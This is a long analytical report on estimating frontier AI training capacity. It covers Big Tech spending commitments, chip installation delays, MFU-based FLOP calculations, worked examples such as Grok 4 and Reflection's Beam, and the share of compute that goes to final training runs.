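In late October 2026, Bloomberg calculated that Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending. Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, breaks this down into $1.3 trillion for leases that have not yet begun and $1.9 trillion for other orders, including equipment, construction and energy. Alphabet accounts for more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times its total a year earlier, and Meta for more than $800 billion.

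The $3 trillion includes both orders the companies will pay for soon and leases that run for 30 years. In August, The Spokesman-Review's *AI data-center race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* put Oracle's leases at $260 billion, mostly for data centers due to open between its 2027 and 2029 fiscal years, on terms of 15 to 19 years. Spread evenly over those terms, that is about $14 billion to $17 billion a year.

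Some of the spending commitments in Bloomberg's total are unrelated to data centers. Meta's include consumer hardware, and Alphabet's and Amazon's include content licences, according to IT之家's *AI 基建掀起军备竞赛*, a Chinese news report on the count. Bloomberg left out existing leases and debt, and used June figures for Microsoft's orders because the company hadn't updated them. It may also have counted some computing twice. For example, Meta rents capacity from Oracle, so the total could include both Meta's promise to pay Oracle and Oracle's promise to pay for the building.

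Morgan Stanley's analysts have a separate count, also roughly $3 trillion, that is easy to confuse with Bloomberg's. It covers seven companies, including Nvidia, and only commitments that don't yet appear on their balance sheets, according to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026). Accounting rules generally keep a signed lease off the balance sheet until the building is ready to use. Both counts differ from money already spent, which Tom's Hardware's *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* puts at $1.1 trillion since 2023 for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

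These commitments are much firmer than a letter of intent, and a company that no longer wanted the capacity could find it hard to get out of its leases. They are strong evidence that the five companies expect to need a great deal of computing power, but they are little help in estimating how much of it will go to training frontier models, because a cloud company with no model of its own would sign the same leases.

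### Purchases as costly signals

In economics and international relations, a costly signal is an action that someone who wasn't serious would lose too much by taking. Observers treat it as better evidence of intentions than a mere claim, which anyone can make. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies this idea to AI. It defines costly signals as statements or actions that will hurt the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it backs down or fails to keep its word.

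CSET distinguishes four types of cost. The table sets its examples from AI policy beside the nearest equivalents for a chip buyer.

| Type of cost | When the sender pays | Example from AI policy | Equivalent for a chip buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Public commitment to test AI models | Public target for chip purchases |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Investment in testing facilities | Non-refundable deposit |
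| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Long-term accounting for the use of AI chips | Rent on a long data-center lease |
| Reducible cost | At once, but it may recover some later | Investment in more interpretable AI models | Price of chips that can earn money |

A high price alone doesn't make a purchase informative. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why in discussing how the United States might reassure rivals who fear its AI. If the United States paid a large sunk cost to show that it had no aggressive plans, its rivals would learn nothing from the payment. An aggressive government would pay too, because it would also want to prevent a pre-emptive attack, perhaps even more than a peaceful one would.

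Chip purchases have the same weakness as evidence of intent to train a leading model. A frontier developer and a cloud company may both pay full price for 100,000 GPUs because both expect to earn the money back. The price shows that the buyer has a serious use for the chips, but that use could be any of several kinds of business.

Chips also differ from the usual examples of a reducible cost. Patell and Guest cite a government that builds bomb shelters to show that it is ready to fight. It recovers some of the cost by following through, because the shelters reduce its losses in a war. A chip buyer can recover its money by following through with a successful model, but it can also do so by abandoning the model and reselling the chips, renting them out or using them to rank advertisements. The part of the price that reveals intent is therefore only what the buyer would lose by giving up:

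cost of giving up = price paid − value of the chips in their next-best use

A buyer that abandons a training plan may lose far less than the price of its chips, because it can rent them out. At the $1.95 an hour that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic paid in 2024, an H100 rented out around the clock would bring in about $17,000 a year and cover its price of roughly $28,200 in 20 months. A real owner would need longer, because it would also have to pay for the building, electricity and staff, and wouldn't have a customer every hour. But rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which made it cheaper to abandon a training plan. Musk's company found a tenant for the whole of Colossus 1 that spring. Buying chips is therefore weaker evidence of a plan to train when they are scarce than during a glut.

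Frontier developers buy more than chips. Training one model on tens of thousands of chips requires a fast network across the whole cluster, whereas a chip answering users' questions mainly needs fast links to its neighbours. A buyer who only wanted to run chatbots or rent out small groups of chips could save money on the network, but the saving is modest, since networking brought in about 11% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the year to January 2025. An expensive network is good evidence that someone will train large models on the site, but weaker evidence of who will do so, because other developers will rent a specialised cluster, as they did with Colossus 1.

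Staff are harder to redirect than GPUs. Few people know how to run a frontier training project, and a company can't easily rent out researchers it has hired at great expense. The researchers may also leave if the company gives their chips to another department. A company that builds a large, tightly connected cluster and hires such a team has given much better evidence of its intentions than one that has only bought GPUs.

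### Why buyers announce their plans or keep quiet

Chip buyers often want several audiences to hear about their plans. A company raising money may want to show investors that it can keep up. OpenAI, for instance, wrote its memo about Anthropic's smaller capacity for investors. When Meta was recruiting leading researchers in 2025, Mark Zuckerberg promised its new AI lab "industry-leading levels of compute", along with very high pay. Researchers who want to run large experiments have good reason to care about such a promise and would soon notice if he broke it.

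A large announced order can also win favourable terms from a supplier, as AMD's warrants suggest, and it gives the supplier a success to advertise. The effect on rivals is harder to predict, because a huge planned cluster might discourage them from trying to keep up or persuade them to order more chips.

Investors don't always welcome such plans. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced plans in early 2026 to invest a combined $610 billion that year and then lost $950 billion in market value, according to The Decoder's *Big Tech commits at least $610 billion to AI*. That reaction makes the plans more credible, since executives who only wanted to please shareholders would have had reason to promise less.

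Buyers have reasons to keep purchases quiet too. A precise chip count helps rivals estimate the size of the next model, and a landlord or power company that knows how urgently a buyer needs a site can charge more. Chinese companies may have to hide chips that US export rules forbid. CSET describes this as a choice to "conceal or reveal" a capability, and notes that openness can conflict with security.

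Companies also have less reason to publicise a plan's failure than its launch. Nvidia and OpenAI announced their letter of intent together, but the public learned of its collapse through a conference remark and unnamed sources. A tally of press releases therefore tends to overstate what companies go on to build. Regulatory filings, on which Bloomberg based its count, are better evidence because a listed company can't leave out a large commitment that has become awkward.

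### From delivery to operation

Epoch AI assumes that a chip starts work between half a quarter and two quarters after the chipmaker records the sale, with a central estimate of one quarter. It acknowledges that detailed evidence is lacking and relies mainly on CoreWeave, which said in May 2025 that it took about three months to turn delivered hardware into paid capacity. By late 2025 CoreWeave was doing this "within weeks". The delay from recorded sale to working chip can be longer than CoreWeave's figures, since the chipmaker may record the sale before the cloud company has the hardware.

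A few months matter because the stock of chips is growing so fast. If all chips take the same time to install, the share in operation is:

share running = 1 ÷ *g*<sup>*t*</sup>

Here *g* is the factor by which the total stock grows in a year and *t* is the delay in years. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025. At that rate, 87% of the chips sold would be running with a delay of half a quarter, 76% with one quarter and 58% with two. If the stock grew by only 10% a year, 95% of the chips would be running even with a two-quarter delay.

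Epoch got similar results using actual sales. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running if chips took one quarter to start operating after they were sold, or about 12 million if they took two. The 4 million difference between these estimates is more than twice what OpenAI was using.

Assuming the same delay for every chip can still produce a wrong estimate. In an extreme example from Epoch, two-thirds of chips sit in storage for a year and buyers install the rest almost immediately. If the stock of chips triples each year, 56% of the chips sold would be running. An analyst who applied the typical delay of one year to all of them would estimate only 33%.

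Some delays affect the whole industry at once. In January 2025, The Information reported that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had cut or postponed some orders for GB200 racks because of overheating and faulty connections between chips. Some customers chose to wait for a later version or take older chips. An analyst who counted the original orders as running GB200s would have overestimated these companies' computing power in early 2025.

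By the end of that year, Microsoft's main problem was finding somewhere to put its chips. In a podcast interview at the start of November, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that the company could end up with chips "sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", and already faced this problem. Microsoft had enough chips but lacked "warm shells", the industry's term for buildings with power and cooling ready for servers. *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big* describes a similar problem in Silicon Valley, where two data centers stood idle because utilities couldn't connect them.

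Nadella didn't say how many chips were waiting, so we can't use his remark to correct an estimate of Microsoft's capacity. It does show that even the largest buyer of Nvidia's chips in 2024 could own idle ones. Epoch argues that such stockpiles can't keep growing for long. A company may buy chips it can't yet install to secure its place in the queue, but it will eventually cut its orders, and the chipmaker's sales will fall. Strong sales over the following year would suggest that most buyers had installed their chips.

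An estimate of a single company's capacity still has to allow for chips that aren't running. Epoch estimates that Meta owned 2.31 million H100e at the end of 2025 and had 1.72 million in operation, with a range of 1.31 to 2.29 million.

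## How large a model could a given number of chips train?

Once an analyst has estimated how many chips a company has running, one multiplication gives the amount of training they could do:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × MFU × seconds

MFU (model FLOP utilization) is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that goes into useful model calculation. The European Commission (2025) gives developers the same formula in guidelines for checking whether a model exceeds the compute thresholds linked to the EU's AI Act. It expects their estimates to be accurate to within 30%. Developers can consult their own records, but outsiders usually have to guess the MFU and the length of the run, and sometimes the type of chip.

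### The four factors

The number of chips means the number working on the same run at the same time. If that number changes during training, the Commission's method is to calculate each period separately and add the results.

Peak speed comes from the chipmaker's specifications. The examples below use the 16-bit figures, which are 312 trillion FLOP per second for an A100 and 989 trillion for an H100.

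MFU is harder to find out. A developer measures it by counting the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the chips process each second, multiplying by the FLOP the model needs per token, and dividing by the chips' combined peak speed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that training a model takes roughly six FLOP per token for each weight. Processing the token takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, and calculating how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many operations.

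MFU differs from the "GPU utilization" that monitoring software displays, though the two are easy to confuse. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) notes that GPU utilization can stay high while MFU drops, because a chip may count as busy while it is held up by slow transfers from memory. An owner who reports 95% GPU utilization therefore hasn't revealed the chips' MFU.

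Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30% to 50% as the typical utilization range for large training runs, but published results vary more widely. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, reports 56% on 128 H100s. *Mecellem Models* (2026), a paper on Turkish legal models, reports about 20% on up to 400 H100s. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports an average of 21% for its model's main training, with peaks of 31%. Assuming 35% is reasonable for a skilled developer, but the true figure could easily be little more than half that.

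The length of a training run is sometimes public. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's took 90 to 100 days. According to Epoch's *Data on AI Models*, longer runs have increased training compute by a factor of four over ten years, and lower-precision number formats have increased it by a factor of eight.

### From 10,000 chips to 100,000

Suppose a company has 10,000 A100s, about as many GPUs as Elon Musk reportedly bought for Twitter in 2023, and runs them for 90 days at 35% MFU. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the training compute is:

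10,000 × (312 × 10<sup>12</sup>) × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 8.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

With 10,000 H100s, only the peak speed changes, and the result is about 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train GPT-4, which came out in March 2023.

| Chips, running for 90 days at 35% MFU | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4's estimated compute |
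|---|---|---|
| 10,000 A100s | 8.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 0.4 |
| 10,000 H100s | 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.3 |
| 100,000 H100s | 2.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 13 |

A news report that mentions "10,000 GPUs" without the type therefore leaves the size of the possible training run uncertain by a factor of three. In early 2023, that was the difference between a run well short of GPT-4's and one slightly larger than GPT-4's. The type of GPU also determines whether the run would cross the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

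The comparison with GPT-4 is rough, because OpenAI hasn't published the model's training compute. Epoch estimated it from second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the run, and gives GPT-4 in its documentation as an example of a "speculative" estimate, a category that allows for errors of up to a factor of 31 in either direction. The ratio between the A100 and H100 results is much more certain, since it comes directly from the specifications.

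With 100,000 H100s, the same 90 days would produce 13 times GPT-4's estimated compute if the larger cluster also achieved 35% MFU. OpenAI used a similar number of newer GPUs for GPT-6 Astra. If those were GB200s, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, they would produce nearly 7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP under the same assumptions.

These totals measure the size of a training run, which isn't the same as the size of the model. For a standard language model, training compute is roughly:

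6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

A developer with 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP could train a model with 405 billion weights on 11 trillion tokens, or one with 100 billion weights on 45 trillion. The chip count doesn't show which the developer will choose.

The second formula can also be used to check the first. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre compared the two kinds of estimate for 23 models for which Epoch had both, and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Epoch prefers to count operations when it can, because estimating from hardware usually requires a guess about MFU.

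### Working backwards from Grok 4

Anyone who knows the chip-hours and total FLOP of a run can calculate its MFU. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a good test because Epoch's estimate of 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP comes from the number of weights and the amount of data, not from the hardware. R&D World reports that training took roughly 31 million H100-hours. At full 16-bit speed, those hours would have yielded 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so the MFU was about 34%, well within the usual range.

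Grok 4, which Musk's company xAI released in 2025, gives a stranger answer. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 246 million H100-hours, as much as 100,000 H100s could supply in about 102 days. It puts the total at approximately 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. At full 16-bit speed the chips would have done:

246 million hours × 3,600 seconds × (989 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 8.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP

Dividing the estimated total by this maximum gives an MFU of 57%. That would be slightly higher than the 56% in *Deep Ignorance*, but on a cluster hundreds of times larger.

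It is even less plausible given how xAI trained the model. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and software adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. Reinforcement learning usually has a much lower MFU than pre-training. If half of Grok 4's chip-hours had gone to reinforcement learning at 10% MFU, the other half would have needed an MFU of 104%, which is impossible.

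One possible explanation is that xAI trained partly or wholly with 8-bit numbers. That would double an H100's peak speed and halve the implied MFU, to about 29%. Epoch doesn't say which precision it assumed.

The FLOP estimate may instead be too high. Epoch based its Grok 4 figures on what it knew about Grok 3 and on assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up training. The Grok 3 figures have the same problem. R&D World reports about 200 million GPU-hours and Epoch estimates 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so the MFU would be 65% at 16-bit or 32% at 8-bit.

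Musk's comparison with Grok 2 suggests a lower total. He said that pre-training Grok 3 took ten times as much compute as Grok 2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*. Epoch estimates that Grok 2 used 3.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so Grok 3 would have used about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>, which implies an ordinary 42% MFU at 16-bit. But Musk also said that xAI's Memphis cluster, Colossus, might be closer to 15 times as powerful as the company's previous supercomputer. Fifteen times Grok 2's compute is 4.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, almost exactly Epoch's figure for Grok 3, though this may be a coincidence.

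Training in 8-bit is the simpler explanation, because it gives both models a normal MFU without changing any of Epoch's numbers. If xAI used 16-bit, Grok 4 more likely took about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the amount 246 million H100-hours would produce at 35% MFU. Epoch warns that its figures are based largely on public statements from xAI that are "often vague", so an error of this size wouldn't be surprising.

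### Why real runs fall short

For most buyers, multiplying the whole fleet by a healthy MFU gives an upper bound. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) helps show why. It describes how Reflection, a developer that publishes its models' weights, pre-trained its Beam model on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 GPUs for 21.9 days.

Reflection used only 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack for the run, to choose the best-performing machines and keep the others as spares. At that rate, 6,144 GPUs would come from 96 racks holding 6,912 GPUs. An outsider who counted all 6,912 and assumed 35% MFU would have estimated 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, enough to reach the EU's threshold.

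The real total was about a third of that. MFU averaged 18%, and only 77% of the 21.9 days went into training steps that Reflection kept. With those values, the hardware formula gives 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Counting operations gives 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, since Beam uses 23.4 billion of its 501.3 billion weights for each token and Reflection trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens. The two estimates are close, which suggests that the lower total is right.

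The estimate depends on the precision of the numbers used in training. Reflection did most of Beam's calculations in 16-bit, although GB300s are faster with shorter numbers. Multiplying a fleet's H100e by the H100's 8-bit speed would overestimate the compute available for a 16-bit run by a factor of two. If the developer trains in 8-bit, as xAI may have done, a 16-bit calculation can be too low, and the ceiling should be calculated with the 8-bit speed.

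**Networking.** Chips lose time exchanging results even in small clusters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* estimates that one common way of dividing up a model has a communication overhead of 10% to 15% with just 64 GPUs. Developers may also split a large model into stages that run on different chips, like an assembly line. The later stages wait for work when a batch begins, and the earlier ones run out of work before it ends. With four stages, this can leave chips idle 15% to 25% of the time.

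The location of a job's chips within the cluster also matters. On a cluster of 512 GPUs, assigning a job to machines at random can make it two to three times slower, because the data must cross a congested network. In Reflection's cluster, connections within a rack were more than ten times as fast as those between racks, so its engineers kept the most demanding data exchanges inside racks. They also cut the time per training step by 10% by replacing one small software routine that left too little of each chip free for communication. Two companies with identical clusters can therefore have quite different training capacity.

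**Mixed chip generations.** *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) reports that in September 2025 the original Colossus had about 200,000 H100s and H200s and about 30,000 GB200s. The Commission's formula averages the chips' peak speeds, which gives Colossus the speed of about 276,000 H100s. But if all 230,000 chips received equal shares of one job, the GB200s would finish early and wait, and the cluster would perform like 230,000 H100s. Engineers can give the GB200s larger shares, or use them for a different job, where they no longer contribute to the main run.

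Beam's training stopped and restarted 103 times, about once every five hours. The median restart took just under ten minutes to complete its first training step, but the cluster needed 34 minutes to return to 90% of normal speed. Reflection estimates that training lost roughly an hour in total to a typical restart. On 19 occasions, training crashed again before the cluster had fully recovered.

If 100,000 chips failed at the same rate per chip, a run would stop about every 19 minutes. A developer that needed an hour to recover each time would make almost no progress. Larger clusters therefore need more reliable equipment and ways to replace a broken machine without stopping all the others. Reliability can improve quickly. After a round of fixes, Reflection spent 92% of the last fifth of its run on productive training.

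A company with chips in different cities can use them for one run, but the links between sites are much slower than those inside a building. If a model with 405 billion weights is trained in copies at two sites, the sites have to combine their corrections to every weight after each training step. At four bytes per correction, that is 1.6 terabytes, which would take 13 seconds to send over a connection of one terabit per second. If a step takes only a few seconds, the chips would spend most of their time waiting. Developers can reduce the waiting by compressing the corrections, exchanging them less often or paying for much faster links. Ontiveros and colleagues describe Google as the master of training across data centers, so counting the chips at several sites together is more reasonable for Google than for most owners.

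**Reinforcement learning.** Most of the work in reinforcement learning is inference, because the model has to generate attempts before they can be scored. It generates them one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read many weights from memory to do a little arithmetic. *EngGPT2* reports an MFU "well below 10%" in post-training. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume an MFU of 15% to 35% for pre-training. For reinforcement learning, they give 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix, which suggests that outsiders know little about it.

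Reflection used about 10,500 GPUs for roughly four weeks of reinforcement learning, more than twice the GPU time it spent on pre-training. Only about a sixth to a fifth of those GPUs were adjusting the model's weights, which is what people usually think of as training. For each of them, 3.9 to 5.4 others were generating attempts for the model to learn from.

Estimates also depend on whether they include the compute used to generate attempts. The Commission's guidelines generally count calculations used to produce private training data, even if the developer later discards some of that data. The Joint Research Centre gives the extreme example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP, while training on that move took about 10<sup>11</sup>, so leaving out the games would omit almost all the compute.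 The same question applies to chips that grade a model's answers. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report that applies the Commission's formula, counts 32 such GPUs as a separate block for each stage of reinforcement learning.

### One large run or many smaller ones

A fleet with a high MFU and few failures may still not produce one enormous model. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) estimates that by December 2025 Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 GPT-4-sized runs a month at 16-bit speeds, or about 70 in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4 took. Lee expected xAI's Colossus 2 to more than double these numbers by the end of 2026.

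Twenty-three such runs total 4.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, close to Epoch's estimate for all of Grok 4's training. Seventy total about 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. But these figures are the site's total output, which is much easier to produce as separate runs than as one, because each run needs a fast network only among its own chips and a failure interrupts only one run.

There is also a limit to how much adding chips can speed up a training run. In each training step, the chips divide a batch of examples among themselves. If the number of chips doubles, either each chip processes half as many examples and spends a larger share of its time communicating, or the batch doubles in size. Beyond a certain batch size, the model learns less from each example, so extra chips save less and less time.

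Developers also want many runs because they don't know in advance which methods will work. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, on the need to be sure that "you've algorithmically got the right thing" before paying for a large run. A bigger site lets researchers test more ideas at once, or test them on larger models. The share of a company's compute used for this work varies, but a new data center can speed up research without making the next released model larger.

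OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, even though its projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, a larger run would have taken longer, and OpenAI probably didn't want to wait while competitors were releasing models. Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it had learned how to scale up post-training productively, as it later did with GPT-6 Astra.

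## How much of a company's computing power goes to training frontier models?

In 2024 OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing power. Only about $0.5 billion of that went to the final training runs of models it released, according to Epoch AI, and the rest went to research and answering users. Even an accurate count of a company's chips can therefore be a poor guide to the size of its next model. For companies with many chips, such as Google and Meta, the count also includes chips used for advertising or by other AI developers.

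### Owning chips and using them

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic now plans to set up its own data centers, but so far both companies have mostly rented from cloud providers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell computing power to Anthropic, resell its Claude models and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*. A chip that Google owns may therefore be training either Gemini or Claude.

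Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, whoever owned the chips. The estimates cover research, training and inference.

| Developer | Central estimate, December 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
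| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta's lab are the widest because their parent companies don't fully disclose how they divide their chips. DeepMind may have had anywhere from just over half as much computing power as OpenAI to more than OpenAI had.

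Alphabet's finance chief has said that about half of the company's AI computing went to Google Cloud in 2025. Some of that half still ran DeepMind's models, because businesses that pay for Gemini usually get it through Google Cloud. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounted for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, which also has to support products such as advertising, translation and maps. The calculation is:

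DeepMind's share = (0.50 × 0.35) + (0.50 × 0.57) = 0.46

Google had about 3.4 million H100 equivalents (H100e) in operation, and 46% of that is just under 1.6 million. Only the 50% split comes from Google. Epoch thinks DeepMind's true share could be between a third and two-thirds.

As a rough check, Alphabet's accounts show $16.8 billion in costs shared across the company in 2025, mostly for AI research and development. OpenAI spent $19 billion on R&D that year, including about $8 billion on compute. Google probably gets more computing for its money because it designs its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. Epoch puts Google's cost at under $1 per H100e-hour, so half of the $16.8 billion would pay for around a million H100e for a year for research alone. A total of 1.6 million looks plausible once the chips that run Gemini for the public are included.

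The estimate for Meta involves even more guesswork, because the company's recommender systems, which choose posts and advertisements, also need many chips. In early 2025 Meta said that most of its capital spending that year would go to this core business rather than to generative AI, but it then began recruiting heavily for its new lab. In mid-2025, analysts on a podcast put the recommenders' share of Meta's GPUs at 50% to 60%. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that about half of the computing power Meta added that year went to the lab. Epoch, which calls its own reasoning "vibe-sy", puts the lab's share of Meta's working chips at 52%, with a range of 33% to 81%.

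Crediting these labs with every chip their parent companies owned would overestimate DeepMind's computing power about threefold and that of Meta's lab more than twofold. SpaceXAI, by contrast, was using nearly all of its own chips at the end of 2025. A few months later it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, which moved about 300,000 H100e from one frontier developer to another without any chip purchase.

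The five developers used about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the world total if 16 million were running. Epoch's lower figure of 12 million would raise the share to 51%, but that figure assumes a longer installation delay, which would also mean that Google and Meta had fewer chips running. Epoch AI concludes that the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Likely users of the rest include smaller developers of language models, companies that run models anyone can download, and businesses using AI for images, biology, robotics or recommendations.

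The table also leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. Including them could raise OpenAI's total by up to 25%, but it would make little difference to an estimate of training capacity, because OpenAI probably can't move those chips to research.

### Developing models and serving users

OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on compute in 2025, about half of it on R&D. In 2024 the R&D share was about 70%. If OpenAI divided its chips the same way as its 2025 spending, it had roughly 900,000 H100 equivalents for developing models at the end of that year.

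That drop shows how serving a successful product can use up new chips. OpenAI's total compute spending rose by about $9 billion between 2024 and 2025, but its R&D portion rose by only about $3 billion, from $5 billion to $8 billion. The other $6 billion or so went to inference. An analyst who assumed that R&D spending had more than doubled along with the total would have overestimated the resources available for new models.

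Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, a split of about 60% to 40%. It derived the inference figure from Anthropic's reported revenue of $4.5 billion and gross margin of 40%, assuming that the other 60% of revenue paid for running the models.

Anthropic's prospectus later showed that the company spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. That is only 8% more than the two press figures combined. The press reports were much less accurate about Anthropic's total expenses, which they put at $9.7 billion when the actual figure was $12.65 billion.

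Developers with less revenue can spend nearly all of their compute budget on R&D. Z.ai, a Chinese company, spent $183 million on R&D compute and about $9 million on inference in the first half of 2025. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, spent $142 million on R&D compute and $38 million on inference in the first nine months of the year.

### R&D and the final run

Epoch AI estimated how much of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to final training runs and how much went to experiments and other work. It started with press reports of $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. The $1 billion was one year's portion of a bill that OpenAI spread over several years, which is presumably why Epoch's estimate of R&D spending, about $5 billion, is higher than the $4 billion reported for training and research.

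Epoch then estimated the cost of the final run for each model OpenAI released from April 2024 to March 2025, including GPT-4.5. It left out the trial runs that prepared for them. The total was about $0.5 billion, which can be compared with OpenAI's other spending:

- R&D as a share of all compute spending: $5 billion ÷ $7 billion ≈ 71%
- Final runs as a share of R&D: $0.5 billion ÷ $5 billion = 10%
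- Final runs as a share of all compute spending: $0.5 billion ÷ $7 billion ≈ 7%

The remaining $4.5 billion of R&D spending was nearly two-thirds of the total, so Epoch AI concluded that most of OpenAI's compute that year went to experiments.

OpenAI might have been unusual, or 2024 might have been an unusual year. Denain and Wu were able to test this after MiniMax and Z.ai sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, because both companies had to disclose what they spent on R&D compute. They also publish most of their models, which makes it easier to estimate the FLOP used to train each one. Denain and Wu converted those FLOP into dollars:

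cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × MFU × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

For example, a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP at 25% MFU takes about 1.1 million chip-hours on chips with the H100's 16-bit speed. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs $2.2 million.

Neither company published its MFU or its prices, so Denain and Wu repeated the calculation 50,000 times, mostly with an MFU between 15% and 35% for pre-training and a price between $1.50 and $3 an hour. The example above would cost between $1.2 million and $5.6 million across those ranges. They compared each company's spending over a year with the models it released in the year starting three months later, because developers pay for much of the work well before a release.

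| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

Final runs took less than a quarter of R&D compute spending at all three companies, although OpenAI spent more than twenty times as much as either of the others. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on its Hailuo video models. One of them, Hailuo 02, could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. That is probably too low, because the R&D total still includes whatever MiniMax spent developing them.

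Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final training runs, since they can copy methods that others have already tested. Such a company could train a fairly capable model with far fewer GPUs than the original developer needed. MiniMax fits this expectation, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to use in training. But Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to show whether the pattern holds.

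These percentages measure money, and final runs' share of FLOP was probably larger because experiments waste more chip time on failed jobs, debugging and gaps between runs. If OpenAI's final runs achieved 35% MFU and the rest of its R&D achieved 15%, the final runs that took 10% of R&D spending would account for 21% of the FLOP.

### How one run can fill much of a fleet

OpenAI's 7% is also an average over a year, while a final run usually lasts a few months at most. During those months, it can take up a much larger part of the fleet:

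share of the fleet during the run = share of the year's compute ÷ fraction of the year that the run lasts

A single training run that used 7% of a company's compute for the year would occupy 28% of its capacity while running if it lasted three months, or about 60% if it lasted six weeks, assuming capacity stayed constant all year.

When a fleet is growing quickly, the share of it that a training run needs depends on when the run takes place. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled during 2024. If it grew at a steady rate, a three-month run using 7% of the year's compute would have needed about half the fleet from January to March, but only 18% from October to December. OpenAI's 7% covered several models, so no single run needed this much.

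A developer must have enough chips for its largest run, even if it needs them for only part of the year. It can use the same chips for experiments or customers the rest of the year. This is one reason low average spending on final runs doesn't rule out very large ones.

The cluster of 100,000 H100s that Meta built in late 2024 to train frontier models was about 15% of its AI computing power at the time. OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs for GPT-6 Astra in 2026. If they were GB200s, 100,000 of them would have been about 15% of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025. The share would have been smaller by the time of the training run if OpenAI's fleet had kept growing.

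### A growing fleet and a smaller run

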